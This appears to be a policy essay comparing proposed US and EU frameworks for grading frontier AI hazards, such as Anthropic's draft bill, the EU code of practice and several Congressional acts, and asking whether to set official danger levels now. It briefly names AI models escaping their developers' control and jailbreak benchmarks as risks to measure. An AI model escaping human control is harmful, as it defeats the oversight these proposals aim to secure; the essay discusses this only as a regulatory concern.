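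Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would test their own models, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the results. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill within 72 hours of finding it. The Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of severe harm. That harm would have to exceed California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

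This is the most exact of the American definitions, but like the state laws it includes no probability. Amodei has since gone further in his outline of 30 November, which includes mandatory safety thresholds and government power to block models that independent tests find unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and it is already in use. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company defines its own risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and decides which tier is unacceptable. METR (2025) wrote a sample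 policy that follows this chapter, and a later version provides for independent external evaluators and for reports on the risks of models that only the company's staff use.

| Proposal | Who defines the danger | Who measures it | What follows | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | Safeguards that match the hazard level | Outline with no named sponsor |
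| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government testers, independent experts and auditors | Developers must meet federal safeguards before release | Principles, not a bill |
| FRONTIER Act | No hazard levels reported | Outside auditors | Disclosure and incident reports | Introduced in the House; under revision |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The bill itself, through a fixed amount of harm | Developers and registered evaluators | A judge can halt a model | Early private draft |
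| EU code of practice | Each developer, for four named dangers | Developers and external evaluators | The Commission can fine companies that break the AI Act | In use by the companies that signed it |

Several other American proposals do not define levels of danger. The SAFE AI Act would require developers to have safety frameworks and would create emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but its three sponsors have released only an outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

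The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. It covers systems based on their training cost and revenue, without any measure of danger. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared.

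The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. President Trump has strongly opposed binding rules on AI. NIST could still publish voluntary hazard levels without a new law, if the administration wanted them.

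### One number or a profile

A single number is easy to put in a law or a contract, and some testers already produce one. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, grades a system's safety by comparing it with a reference system. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, three systems earned "Very Good", meaning somewhat better than the reference, and none earned "Excellent". A buyer can use the grade to compare systems, but it doesn't show whether the reference system is safe enough.

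Combining different dangers is harder. Suppose a scale runs from 0 to 4, and two models have these levels:

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The models get the same average, although model A may be able to break into a power company. The Department of Energy can add up different radioactive materials because they all cause harm through radiation dose. A cyberattack, an epidemic and an AI system that people can't switch off have no such common unit. Expected harm could serve as one in principle, but no estimates exist for biological weapons, and those for cybercrime are mostly guesses.

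Gray Swan (2026) publishes a full list of results instead of a grade. Its public Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December, has 17 benchmarks on subjects that include chemical and biological risks, cheating, hidden malicious instructions, data protection and bias. The company pays for the evaluations itself and lets others reuse the data. Researchers can learn much more from these results than from a grade, but a regulator would still have to decide which of the 17 are relevant to catastrophic risk and which safeguards each score should require.

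A short profile with one level for each kind of catastrophe seems the best compromise. Filters against dangerous biology do nothing about cyberattacks, so their strictness should depend on the biological level. Protection against theft should match the highest level in the profile, because a thief who copies a model gets all its abilities. Model A would therefore need the strongest protection against theft and against misuse for hacking, but fairly light biology filters.

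Levels described in words also partly answer an objection from sceptics. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues for examining the assumptions behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". A score such as 6.95 implies more accuracy than anyone can justify. A level with a published test is easier to dispute, because a critic can repeat the test or show that it has little to do with the threat. A regulator would still need a separate limit on the combined risk.

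### Setting levels now or waiting

The case for waiting to adopt an official scale is that the tests aren't ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for federal rules because its main requirements depend on evaluation methods, metrics and certified assessors that "do not yet exist". Building them would take several years. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of research and regulation to become safe. A premature scale could also do harm, because companies might train models to pass the official test and an outdated low rating could reassure people about a dangerous model.

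The comparison with aviation also supports the other side. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes, and Semafor concedes that people could not rely on learning from accidents if AI could permanently escape human control.

The US government is also already making decisions about dangerous models without a public scale. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models under an export-control order and a two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6. Since August the White House has had a framework for testing models before release, but it is voluntary and confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results.

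De Mooy proposes making the threshold for AI systems public while keeping the sensitive parts of the assessment secret. Export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. An AI threshold could name the capability that triggers a review without revealing the test questions. Companies would then know their obligations, though outsiders still couldn't repeat the test.

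In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the Senate asking it to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. This supports having official levels more strongly than it supports any particular deadline. The companies' own thresholds are also imperfect, and a company can change them just as its models reach them.

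CVSS shows that a standard can start rough and improve. Its first version appeared in 2005, and its maintainers have replaced it several times since. But security teams see thousands of new flaws every year, so they soon find out where the scores are misleading. People would have far less experience to draw on when correcting a scale for catastrophes, and a mistake near the top of that scale could lead to many deaths.

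The sensible time to make a scale official differs by danger. For cyberattacks, NIST could publish provisional levels within six months, using existing simulated networks, and give each level an expiry date so that it doesn't stay in force after its test is outdated. For loss of control, it could start with mandatory reports of incidents and near-misses, which would provide the record needed to build a scale. For biological weapons, the tests can't yet show which level a model belongs to, so an official level would mainly be a decision about how much caution to require, and the agencies should say so.

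A 2025 bill would allow more time. It would put a programme for testing advanced AI in the Department of Energy and, according to Biometric Update, give the energy secretary 360 days to recommend permanent rules based on the results. Testing first would probably produce better levels, but a year without provisional levels would leave that year's most capable models under their developers' own rules.
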